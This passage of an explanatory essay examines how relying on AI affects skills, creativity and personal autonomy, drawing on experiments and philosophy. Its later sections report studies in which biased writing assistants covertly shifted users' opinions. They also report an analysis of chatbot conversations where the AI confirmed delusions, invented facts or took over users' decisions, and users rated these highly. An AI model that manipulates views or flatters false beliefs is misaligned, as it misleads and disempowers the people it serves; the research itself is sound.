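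Only the fourth session provides evidence on whether the effects last, and it is the weakest part of the study. Its 18 participants were split between two directions of switching, so each comparison rests on about nine people. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it would have needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, but 18 people would be far too few for a more ordinary one too.

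The participants were also writing about topics they had covered in earlier sessions. People may approach a familiar topic differently, or with less effort, whatever tool they used the first time. Stanković and colleagues suggest adding groups that return to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, which would show how much of the change comes from familiarity. The former ChatGPT users also had less practice at writing unaided during the study, since this was their first unaided essay and the unaided writers had already written three.

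The memory results are hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Its results section reports that in the last session, people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than people who had switched the other way. Its discussion section reports the opposite. If the results section is right, people remember an essay better when they have written it themselves, and using ChatGPT earlier did no obvious lasting damage to their memory.

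The brain recordings can't settle the question either. Stanković and colleagues point out that the paper counts a connection as significant when it is stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. Lower connectivity could also reflect lower motivation or a different way of working. In one frequency band, ChatGPT users had more significant connections than unaided writers.

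People who used a search engine quoted their own essays just as well as people who used no tool. This doesn't fit a simple rule that handing over more work creates more debt.

### Skills and basic capacities

How long an effect lasts probably depends on the kind of ability affected. Cash and colleagues expect learned skills to fade without practice, but they expect people to keep basic capacities such as working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds).

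Their reasoning about basic capacities starts from research showing that practising a memory task makes people better at that task but hardly changes their working memory in general. If extra practice barely raises a capacity, somewhat less practice seems unlikely to lower it much. Someone who gives up long division may get slower at it, but she still uses her working memory to follow a conversation or cook dinner.

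This argument is plausible but indirect. A capacity could already be near its limit in ordinary life, so that more exercise would not improve it but much less exercise would harm it. The argument is also weaker for children, whose abilities are still developing. Dolan reports that Cash and colleagues leave open whether AI use in early childhood carries special risks, and how long-term use affects people's ability to monitor their own thinking.

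The psychologist Umberto León Domínguez is more worried. He argues that people who let chatbots produce complete plans may fail to develop executive functions, the mental processes behind planning and problem-solving, just as nobody gets good at basketball without playing. The disagreement is partly about which abilities are at risk. The basketball comparison fits learned skills such as planning a spring campaign, which the garden-centre employee will probably get worse at if she stops doing it. It fits working memory less well, because she uses that all day, for example to keep the budget in mind while she thinks about the weather.

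The effects on creativity may or may not last. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) propose that long-term reliance on AI weakens people's ability to come up with ideas, and suggest ways to test this. The Peking students showed no such decline, but five days of use is a weak test of a long-term effect.

A simple calculation shows why short experiments could miss a real loss of skill. Suppose a person loses 10% of a skill each month and regains some through practice:

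skill next month = 0.9 × skill now + practice

If practice adds 8 points a month, her skill stays at 80, because at that level she also loses 8 points a month. If she hands half of this work to a chatbot, practice adds only 4 points a month. Her skill then falls to 76 after one month, 61 after six and 51 after a year, and eventually settles at 40. After five days it has fallen by less than a point, which is too little for any experiment with 61 people to detect.

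The numbers are invented, and real skills don't all fade at this rate. But the example also shows that practicing less doesn't necessarily destroy a skill. Cash and colleagues limit their warning to people who "completely offload" their skills to AI.

### Forgetting and relearning

In the same calculation, the loss is reversible. If the employee returns to her old amount of practice after a year, her skill rises from 51 to about 65 in six months and 72 in twelve. Research on memory suggests she would recover faster, because people usually relearn things more quickly than they first learned them.

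The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in experiments on himself, published in 1885. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed how long it took to learn them again. He called the difference "savings":

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

About an hour after learning a list, Ebbinghaus could relearn it in 44% less time than it first took him. The time saved fell to 34% after a day but was still 21% after a month. Most of the forgetting therefore happened early, a pattern that Barcaui calls one of the most robust findings in memory research. Even when Ebbinghaus could no longer recite a list, some trace of it remained and made relearning easier.

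Meaningless syllables are among the easiest things to forget, so these percentages don't apply directly to professional skills. People usually retain skills they have practised for years much better, as the airline pilots in the simulator did with hand-flying.

Losing a skill is less alarming than never learning it in one respect, because someone who once had the skill can relearn it quickly, while a beginner who has always used a chatbot would have to start from scratch. She can still learn the skill, but perhaps at an age or in a job that leaves less time for it. Even an experienced planner benefits from quick relearning only if she has some warning that she will need the skill.

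None of the experiments described here retrained people after they had used AI, so we don't know how quickly they recover. The experiments also can't show what happens when later learning depends on what a student missed. A student who copied her way through fractions may struggle with algebra, which builds on them, and fall further behind. Or algebra lessons may give her the practice with fractions that she skipped, and the gap could close without anyone noticing. The Turkish school experiment can't distinguish between these outcomes because it tested students straight after each practice session.

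## Which ways of using AI build skill or widen ideas?

Some people have become better at their work after using AI, even when they later worked without it. The best evidence comes from customer-support staff and professional players of the board game Go. Both groups used AI differently from students who copy answers from a chatbot, and the differences suggest what makes AI useful for learning.

### Support staff during breakdowns

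In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat for a large business-software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. It followed each conversation and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

With the AI assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and newer agents improved most. Agents with two months' experience did as well with AI as those with more than six months did without it. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also reports signs that AI can disrupt how top performers work.

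The assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, which let the researchers measure how agents performed without it. During these breakdowns, agents' chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they ever had the assistant, whereas dependence on it would be expected to make them slower. Agents were hardly faster during breakdowns after one month with the assistant, but they were faster after three months. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement.

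Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that these estimates are noisy, because breakdowns were rare and customers may have brought different problems during them. The effect is also suspiciously large. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before when the assistant was working, so taken literally, the figures mean that agents worked faster without it. Some agents still had access during breakdowns, so some of the chats counted probably had AI suggestions. The researchers also knew only how long each of these chats took, not whether the agent had solved the problem.

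Even so, the results show no sign of deskilling over those months. One reason may be that agents kept practising. On an ordinary day, the assistant offered no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, so agents handled those alone.

The weaker agents seem to have learned to write like the stronger ones. The semantic similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after they got the assistant. The assistant may therefore have both built skill and made people more alike. This similarity doesn't harm a customer with a payroll problem. But the best agents also followed the suggestions increasingly often, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that future versions of the AI will have fewer original solutions to learn from.

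### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and players could soon study with programs stronger than any human. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used one of these programs to score each move:

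decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the program's best move − chance of winning after the player's move)

The average quality of professionals' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. On the scale used, a move scores 97 if it gives a 52% chance of winning and the program's choice gives 55%. Professionals play their tournament games without AI, so their unaided performance improved.

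The players also became more adventurous. In each game, the first move to create a sequence nobody in the records had played before began to come earlier. Before AI, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AI, the gap was 0.09 points, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 60% of the players' moves differed from the program's top-ranked move, and those moves improved too. Moves made after the first 20 also improved, although 99% of games have left all recorded sequences behind by then. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't exclude all copying, since some of the differing moves could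 be the program's second-ranked move, which the player may also have seen on screen.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment in which Go players with access to the new AI programs improved significantly, while players in the South Korean army, who had no access, did not. This helps show that AI caused the improvement, which a before-and-after comparison can't do.

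The effect on the variety of play across all players was smaller. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the first two moves, which shape much of what follows, in 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, then resumed its earlier pace of change. Variety rose moderately, but no new family of openings appeared, and play remained less varied than in the 1960s and 1970s. Most of the decline since then came before AlphaGo, as many small communities of players merged into a few large ones. AI seems to have helped individuals find new moves without restoring the lost variety.

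### What the two settings have in common

Support agents and Go players both find out quickly whether a piece of advice works. An agent who tries a more sympathetic phrase sees how the customer reacts and can try it again with the next one. Tsipursky suggests that this feedback explains why the agents learned while the students in the Turkish maths lessons did not. He calls this a hypothesis because no experiment has varied the feedback while holding everything else constant.

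Both groups also had a reason to understand the advice. Go players know that an opponent may play a move the program never showed them, and support agents know that a customer may ask a follow-up question. A student who copies the answer to a fraction problem doesn't need to understand it until the exam.

Unlike a chatbot's finished plan, a Go program can also score any move, including the player's own. A player can therefore choose a move, check its score, and work out what was wrong with it. Beheim describes the programs as tools for teaching and reviewing games, which fits this practice of deciding first and checking afterwards. The garden-centre employee gets much less feedback from her chatbot. She'll learn in early summer how well the campaign sold, but not how her own plan would have done, and she can't try that plan until the following spring.

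### Thinking first, then asking

In *Borrowed or kept*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the order of work by randomly assigning people a way of working, whereas people in the fractions experiments chose how to use the AI.

They recruited 900 Chinese-speaking students and early-career workers online. After a short essay to measure their starting ability, everyone wrote an argumentative essay of 300 to 500 words, either on banning private cars from city centres or on a four-day working week. They did so in one of three ways:

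- **Reasoning first.** The AI stayed hidden until participants submitted their own position and an outline of three to five points. They then had to compare their points with the AI's, record at least one disagreement and write the final text in their own words.
- **Adopting the answer.** Participants were free to have the AI write the arguments and paragraphs, and the instructions told them to use the output with minimal changes.
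- **No AI.** Participants wrote alone.

About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote on the other topic without AI. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in scored the essays' reasoning from 1 to 7. The main analysis covers 659 people.

| Group | Minutes on first essay | Unaided reasoning, compared with the no-AI group (95% interval) | Change from own starting essay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
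| Reasoned first | 14.2 | +0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | +0.17 |
| Adopted the answer | 13.1 | −0.38 (−0.59 to −0.18) | −0.49 |
| No AI | 13.3 | – | −0.02 |

People who had adopted the AI's answer reasoned worse on their own than people who had never had AI, by a small but clear margin (d = −0.28). People who had reasoned first did better than the no-AI group, but that difference could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The three groups' unaided essays did not differ significantly in originality, so the experiment gives no evidence that thinking first leads to more original ideas later.

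Missed practice is again a possible explanation. People who adopted the answer had done little writing before the second essay, while the others had just written a full one. The adopters' scores also fell below their own starting level, which missed practice alone wouldn't cause. But everyone may have been tired by then, and practice may have offset the tiredness in the other groups. Liu and colleagues recommend adding a group that spends the first session on an unrelated task, which would show how much practice matters.

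The reasoning-first group formed a position, looked for disagreements and rewrote the text, while the adopters did none of these, so the experiment can't show which of these steps helped. It also doesn't show how much harm ordinary use does, because the adopters were told to copy nearly everything and few people use AI that way. Nor did it test whether the effects lasted into the following week.

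The group sizes are another reason for caution. The researchers assigned people in blocks of six, two to each group, within six categories of participant, yet the groups had 278, 294 and 328 members. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to unfinished blocks, but those could explain a gap of only about 12 people. If some people left after assignment and weren't counted, the groups may be less comparable than they seem, although their starting essays earned similar scores.

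### The price of making people think

Designers call features that force this kind of effort "cognitive forcing functions". Buçinca and colleagues introduced them to AI-assisted decisions in 2021, changing the interface to prompt people to think analytically before relying on the AI. Welzel and Vincent report in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) that these designs reduced overreliance but often made the system harder to use and less satisfying.

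Reasoning first can take little extra time. In the essay experiment, people who did so spent about a minute longer on their first essay than those who adopted the answer, roughly 9% more, and reported more effort. For a student, better unaided reasoning seems worth an extra minute, but Liu and colleagues concede that few people would impose such a sequence on themselves. It also may not suit every purpose, since an experienced planner who needs a routine notice by noon has little to gain from writing an outline first.

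Welzel and Vincent built a writing tool that shows people, as they type, how closely their text matches the AI's suggestion, and leaves them to decide whether to change it. Four students tried it while thinking aloud, and it seemed to make them more aware of how much they were reusing. A test this small can reveal design faults, but it can't show that the tool changes people's writing, let alone their skill.

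Designers can also make checking easier. Welzel and Vincent cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance only when they make checking the AI easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Users may be less likely to resent this approach because it suits their wish to save effort. It should help them catch errors, but checking an argument does not give them practice in constructing one.

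### People who already think this way

Some people may plan and check without an interface that makes them do so. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, studied such people at a technology consulting firm, randomly giving some employees access to AI. According to Tulane University's *New Tulane study finds generative AI can boost employee creativity* (2025), 250 employees took part during a regular working week, and the tool was ChatGPT. Both supervisors and outside evaluators judged the employees with AI more creative.

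In the paper's abstract, Sun and colleagues write that AI increased employees' creativity, "especially" for those with strong metacognitive strategies, which are habits such as thinking through the steps of a task, checking whether an approach is working, and changing it when it isn't. Tulane University and MIT Sloan, where some of the researchers work, went further and announced that AI helped only employees with good strategies. The stronger wording probably comes from the paper's theory that even the most advanced models may fail to help people who lack these habits. A manager who read only the announcements might wrongly conclude that AI doesn't help anyone else.

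Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call cognitive job resources. AI gives employees information and takes over some tasks, which lets them alternate between hard and easy work or take a mental break. Breaks can help people escape a fixed way of thinking. Employees who monitor their own work should benefit more because they know what information they are missing and when to stop.

The experiment randomised access to AI but not these habits, so employees who plan carefully may have gained more for some other reason, such as greater experience. Sun and colleagues point out that training can develop metacognitive strategies, but it would take a separate test to find out whether newly trained employees gain as much from AI as people who have always worked this way. The ratings also cover only creativity at work with AI, so they don't show what employees could do without it.

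### Ten storytellers instead of one

Good habits may help one person get more from AI, but they won't keep ideas varied across people if everyone gets the same suggestions. Wan and Kalman (2025) argue in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* that the stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment converged because everyone was given ideas from the same prompt. They repeated the experiment with more varied ideas.

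Researchers had one AI model invent ten characters with different backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, then asked GPT-4o for 30 story ideas that each character might write. Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, produced the most distinctive set, including a floating hotel that drifts into space. Elena, an entrepreneurial graphic-novel fan from North America, produced the least distinctive, perhaps because her profile is close to what the model writes by default. Ideas from different characters were less similar on average (82.9 on a 100-point scale) than 30 ideas from Doshi and Hauser's original prompt (91.0).

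A hundred people in the UK then wrote stories in the same three groups as in the original experiment, and the researchers analysed 97 of them. The table compares each AI group's similarity score with that of the unaided writers in the same experiment.

| Experiment | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Doshi and Hauser, one prompt | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |
| Wan and Kalman, ten characters | −0.5 points | −0.4 points |

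Neither difference in the new experiment was statistically significant. The published figures imply 95% confidence intervals of about −1.4 to 0.4 points for one idea and −1.3 to 0.6 for five, so increases as large as the original ones are unlikely, but smaller ones are possible. Wan and Kalman also suggest that AI made the stories more varied. Two of their statistical models support this for the one-idea group, and the stories written with AI contained more descriptive and emotional words. But a more cautious analysis, which counted each story only once, found no significant difference, and Wan and Kalman say larger experiments are needed.

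The new experiment had no group with ideas from the old prompt, and its participants and AI model differed from those in the original experiment. This makes it harder to credit the ten characters with removing the convergence. Wan and Kalman also did not test whether the varied ideas still made individual stories more creative, so some of the original benefit could have been lost too.

Individuals can ask a model to answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps. De Freitas and colleagues recommend this but note that some characters work better than others. They also suggest asking for short summaries of several ideas, then telling the model to make them bolder and more distinct before it develops any of them. This makes a model's ideas more varied, but similar instructions have almost no effect on people. Someone trying to get past a typical first answer can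 therefore sensibly give this job to the AI.

In the experiment, though, the researchers made sure that the writers' ideas came from different characters, and nobody does this for rival garden centres. If a marketing website recommends the stamp-collecting engineer and every planner uses that character, their campaigns may become similar again. The companies that run chatbots are better placed to vary the suggestions, because they can see that many people are asking the same question.

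### Will people choose the harder way?

The *International AI Safety Report* names two further measures, reliance drills and AI literacy. In a reliance drill, an organisation plants mistakes in AI advice to see whether its staff notice. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work and where they fail.

The experiment with tables of greenhouse gas emissions worked much like a drill. Participants caught most garbled numbers but missed most figures that broke a rule, so an organisation that planted only obvious mistakes could wrongly conclude that its staff were vigilant. Drills might also teach people if they learn straight away what they missed, as the combination of feedback and payment in Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests. But a drill only tests whether people can judge an answer. An employer who wants to know whether they could produce one themselves would also need to have them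 work without AI.

One objection to such measures, raised in the same report, is that people delegate to AI because it is convenient. Someone can know that chatbots make mistakes and still not want to spend an afternoon on a plan that a chatbot can write in a minute. Literacy corrects false beliefs about the tool, but those beliefs are only part of the reason people rely on it.

The researchers who ran the fractions experiments regard such fixes as marginal unless developers train AI for users' long-term ability. Today's chatbots are designed to give a complete answer immediately, whereas a good mentor sometimes holds back so that a student can learn. Current training encourages complete answers because raters usually prefer answers that solve the problem. To reward a model for building ability, a developer would have to find out what users could do alone weeks later and work out which of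 the model's answers had contributed. That is much slower and more expensive than asking for a rating.

The other measures seem to have had more than a marginal effect under controlled conditions. Liu and colleagues used the same model with the same hidden instructions for both AI groups, and changed only the interface and the directions to participants. These changes produced a gap of 0.59 points in unaided reasoning. The guided tutor in the Turkish school also avoided the plain chatbot's harm without any retraining of the model, though its students learned no more than they would have from books.

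Outside such conditions, the researchers' doubts are more convincing, because a person who finds one chatbot tiresome can open another. But a model trained to hold back would face the same competition. A school can require everyone to use the version that asks for an outline first, at least in the classroom, but the garden-centre employee with a campaign due that afternoon would have to choose it herself.

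## Does relying on AI answers make people less autonomous?

Suppose the garden-centre employee asks a chatbot about her own career instead of her employer's spring campaign. It suggests that she get a certificate in retail management, apply for an area manager's job within two years, and move to a larger chain if she doesn't get it. She reads the plan twice, likes it and enrols on the course.

The employee can follow one plan and still be an autonomous person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy as a general condition, which most adults have, from autonomy in a particular matter. A smoker who can't quit, for example, may still run the rest of his life well. The narrower question is whether this career decision is the employee's own, and philosophers disagree about what would make it so.

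### One career plan, different verdicts

People have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish he didn't. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that a person acts freely when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by, and philosophers later adopted this as a model of autonomy. The employee passes Frankfurt's test if she wants the area manager's job and, on reflection, is glad to let that ambition guide her, even though it came from a chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on accounts of this kind, a person's autonomy doesn't depend on where her attitudes came from or how well informed they are.

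Gerald Dworkin proposed a similar test and later loosened it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, his 1988 version doesn't require a person to identify with her motives, as long as she could change them after reflecting freely. If the employee drifted into the course without asking whether she wants the career, Dworkin could still call her autonomous, provided she was able to ask and to withdraw.

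Both tests rely on reflection, which a chatbot can also influence. If the employee asks whether the plan suits her and the chatbot assures her that it does, her approval comes from the same source as the plan. To check that approval, she would have to reflect again, perhaps with the same chatbot's help. Critics of Frankfurt warned of this endless regress long before chatbots existed.

John Christman responds by looking at how the motive arose. On his view, roughly, a motive is a person's own if she wouldn't reject it on learning how she came to have it, as long as nothing is distorting her judgement at the time. Suppose a training company had paid the chatbot's developer to favour its courses. If the employee would drop the plan on finding out, Christman would deny that her choice was autonomous, however much she likes the plan now. If she would keep it anyway, he could accept it as hers.

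On relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar helped develop, people also need self-respect and self-trust to form their own point of view, and other people can build these up or destroy them. An employee whose managers have always told her she can't make decisions may approve of the plan because she thinks her own opinion is worthless. Frankfurt's test would miss this. Some relational theorists go further and deny that anyone under another's authority is autonomous, even if she freely chose to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this view could limit autonomy to ways of life that a particular political outlook accepts.

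Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity, agency and competence. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own, not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. One answer can affect these parts in opposite ways. The employee may gain agency by learning about a certificate she had never heard of, and lose a little competence by leaving the planning to an AI.

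Small changes to the story show where the verdicts differ:

| What happened | Who could call her choice autonomous | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the plan without asking whether she wants it, but could ask and withdraw | Dworkin (1988) | Frankfurt |
| The chatbot secretly favoured a paying company, and she would mind if she knew | Frankfurt | Christman; Bengio and colleagues, on authenticity |
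| She approves of the plan because she thinks her own judgement is worthless | Frankfurt | Relational theorists |
| She approves of the plan but can no longer reconsider it without the chatbot | Frankfurt | Dworkin (1988); Bengio and colleagues, on competence |

Frankfurt's theory most readily counts a contented user as autonomous. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in the last three rows needs a theory in which autonomy also depends on the user's history, confidence or abilities.

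### Skipped reasoning and borrowed goals

If the employee made her own career plan, she would have to decide how much she cares about money, free time and living near her parents. The chatbot's plan already contains a trade-off between these, so she can accept it without deciding. This is the argument that AI bypasses people's reasoning. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* cites a review in which Catena allows that AI may either bypass or improve a person's reasoning, and that its influence may be undue or supportive.

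A defender of chatbots can answer that the employee still judges the finished plan, as she would judge a careers adviser's. *Personal Autonomy* supports part of this answer. To act at all, a person has to treat her own judgement as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone's advice. But this is also true of people deceived by a skilled manipulator, so it can't show that the employee governs herself well. People in experiments adopted wrong answers at high rates, which suggests that they sometimes give an answer very little scrutiny before accepting it.

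A subtler worry is that someone else has framed the options. The employee could argue with every step of the plan without noticing that its goal was promotion, when she might prefer to open a café, or to work four days a week and stay where she is. But other people always influence which options we consider. Parents, friends and careers advisers have their own ideas of a good career, and most of them press those ideas harder than a chatbot does. The objection to AI therefore needs evidence that it changes people's views in a way they don't notice or can't resist.

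### Do AI suggestions change people's views?

Jakesch and colleagues provided the first well-known evidence in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short social media post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, with hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media.

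People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for its side. The effect was largest among those who wrote fastest, so some accepted its suggestions just to finish sooner. But convenience can't explain the whole effect, because participants wrote an average of 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post moved towards the assistant's side.

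Afterwards everyone answered a survey. Of those who had written alone, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant's suggestions favoured it. When the answers were converted to a scale, opinion had shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction, which is small. Only about 30% of people recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced when they contradicted the person's own opinion, and only 10% did when they agreed with it.

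Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues used a stronger design in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote with a slanted assistant based on GPT-3.5, some wrote alone, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. The assistant moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

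The comparison with the list matters because a good argument should sometimes change a person's mind. If people had changed their views only because they learned something, there would be little reason to say they had lost autonomy. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the study, concludes that new information doesn't fully explain the effect, so writing with the suggestions seems to contribute to it. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or arguments for one side may come to mind more easily, but the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between such explanations.

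About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. This suggests that reading the suggestions can be enough to shift someone's opinion. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because people chose for themselves whether to accept any of the assistant's words.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who then wrote with a slanted AI assistant moved towards its position, while people who wrote alone didn't move. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand, or telling others immediately afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who used the AI called its suggestions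 "reasonable and balanced".

What the failed warnings mean for autonomy depends on why they failed. Christman asks whether people would reject a view once they knew where it came from. The participants who heard about the bias afterwards kept their new opinions, so perhaps they were content with them. Or perhaps they found the bias hard to correct for, since learning that an assistant was biased doesn't tell someone how much of her opinion came from it. To test which explanation is right, researchers could show people their original answers next to their new ones and ask which they stand by.

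AI can also affect non-political judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI they didn't know was biased. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. This shows that the AI influenced them, but not necessarily that it made them less autonomous, because reconsidering after a disagreement is often sensible.

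The writing experiments give good evidence that a slanted assistant can shift people's opinions without their noticing. But they measured opinions only in the short term, and the researchers had made the assistants argue for one side. An ordinary chatbot may lean one way on some subjects, but probably less consistently. The participants also weren't choosing goals for their own lives. People usually know and care more about their careers than about fracking, which should make them harder to sway on career choices, though they also have more reason to ask for advice.

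Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before using AI, so that he knows the "seed" of an idea is his. If the employee did the same, she could see whether promotion was on her list before the chatbot mentioned it.

### Conversations that people rate highly

Experiments can't show how often something like this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation when her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't truly hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This is close to a lack of authenticity, but it also covers inaccurate beliefs.

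A conversation rarely reveals what someone really values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated this potential in each conversation on a scale from none to severe. A user who keeps asking "what should I do" about important decisions would show moderate potential, even if the advice suits her perfectly.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirms delusions or invents facts, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

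Some people showed signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, they had acted on the AI's advice or sent its words and then regretted it. Some had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and said things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, people had adopted false beliefs, which led some to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

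Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (2026), an essay by a university teacher, treats this as proof that users reward the behaviour that erodes their autonomy.

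The data aren't enough to support that conclusion. A high rating for a conversation with potential for harm may come from someone who received good advice, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer. When people showed signs of having acted against their own values, ratings were well below average. More troublingly, people who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know that anything was wrong.

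Training models on such ratings could encourage the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will favour and then used to train chatbots. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over someone's judgement, then used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so the preference model neither worsened nor reduced the problem on these prompts.

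The study covers real conversations, but its ratings are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Other companies' chatbots may behave differently. Among conversations that users rated, potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that people were relying on Claude more, or that a different mix of users was leaving ratings.

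### When refusing becomes difficult

That study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time. Some users were clearly already dependent. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude about nearly every action, including whether to shower or eat first. The teacher who wrote the EDUCAUSE essay describes students who know they rely on AI too much but feel unable to stop, including one who felt "stupid" when drafting alone. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is.

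*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how such dependence develops. Each time a person hands a decision to AI, she gets less practice at deciding, and nothing prompts her to notice. Past some threshold, she finds it hard to take back control because she has lost confidence and skill. She may eventually prefer to let AI decide, which the paper calls "preference inversion". The paper doesn't measure the threshold, and much of its evidence that ability declines comes from studies that can't establish this, including the Polish colonoscopy study and the essay study with brain recordings.

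The theory does bring out a disagreement between philosophers. The student who wishes she could stop resembles the smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't, and Frankfurt would agree that she has lost some autonomy. Once her preference has inverted, she no longer minds, and by his test she has regained her autonomy. That is hard to believe if all she did was give up. Dworkin's later view handles the case better, because it counts her as less autonomous while she can't change her ways on reflection, whether or not she wants to.

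People can also depend on AI in general and still be able to refuse a particular answer. Someone who can't cook depends on restaurants but can still leave a bad one. Similarly, the employee who can't plan a career alone could take the chatbot's plan to her manager, a friend or a rival chatbot. She loses the power to refuse only if she has nowhere else to go or if every source gives her much the same plan. The second is a real possibility with chatbots, because models from different companies tend to give similar answers.

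### Experts, delegation and notebooks

Nobody works out everything for themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. They had to trust one another, as everyone else has to trust them. If relying on other people's word destroyed autonomy, no educated person would be autonomous. Sharma and colleagues likewise accept that a patient who defers to her doctor isn't disempowered as long as the doctor's actions serve what she considers her own interests.

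They add, however, that medicine protects patients who defer by training doctors in ethics and requiring them to respect patients' choices. A doctor can also lose her licence. The employee has less basis for deciding how far to trust a chatbot. She can look at its record on questions she could check, but a good record on tax forms is little evidence that its career advice is sound.

What she takes on trust also matters. She can sensibly get a fact, such as the average salary of an area manager, from someone who knows it, but whether the salary is worth the travelling depends on what she cares about. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that a person who accepts a moral view on someone's word may be right without understanding why, and so be unable to apply it to the next case. Something similar seems true of advice about how to live. If the employee's circumstances change, she'll need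 to know why she wanted the job in order to decide whether she still does.

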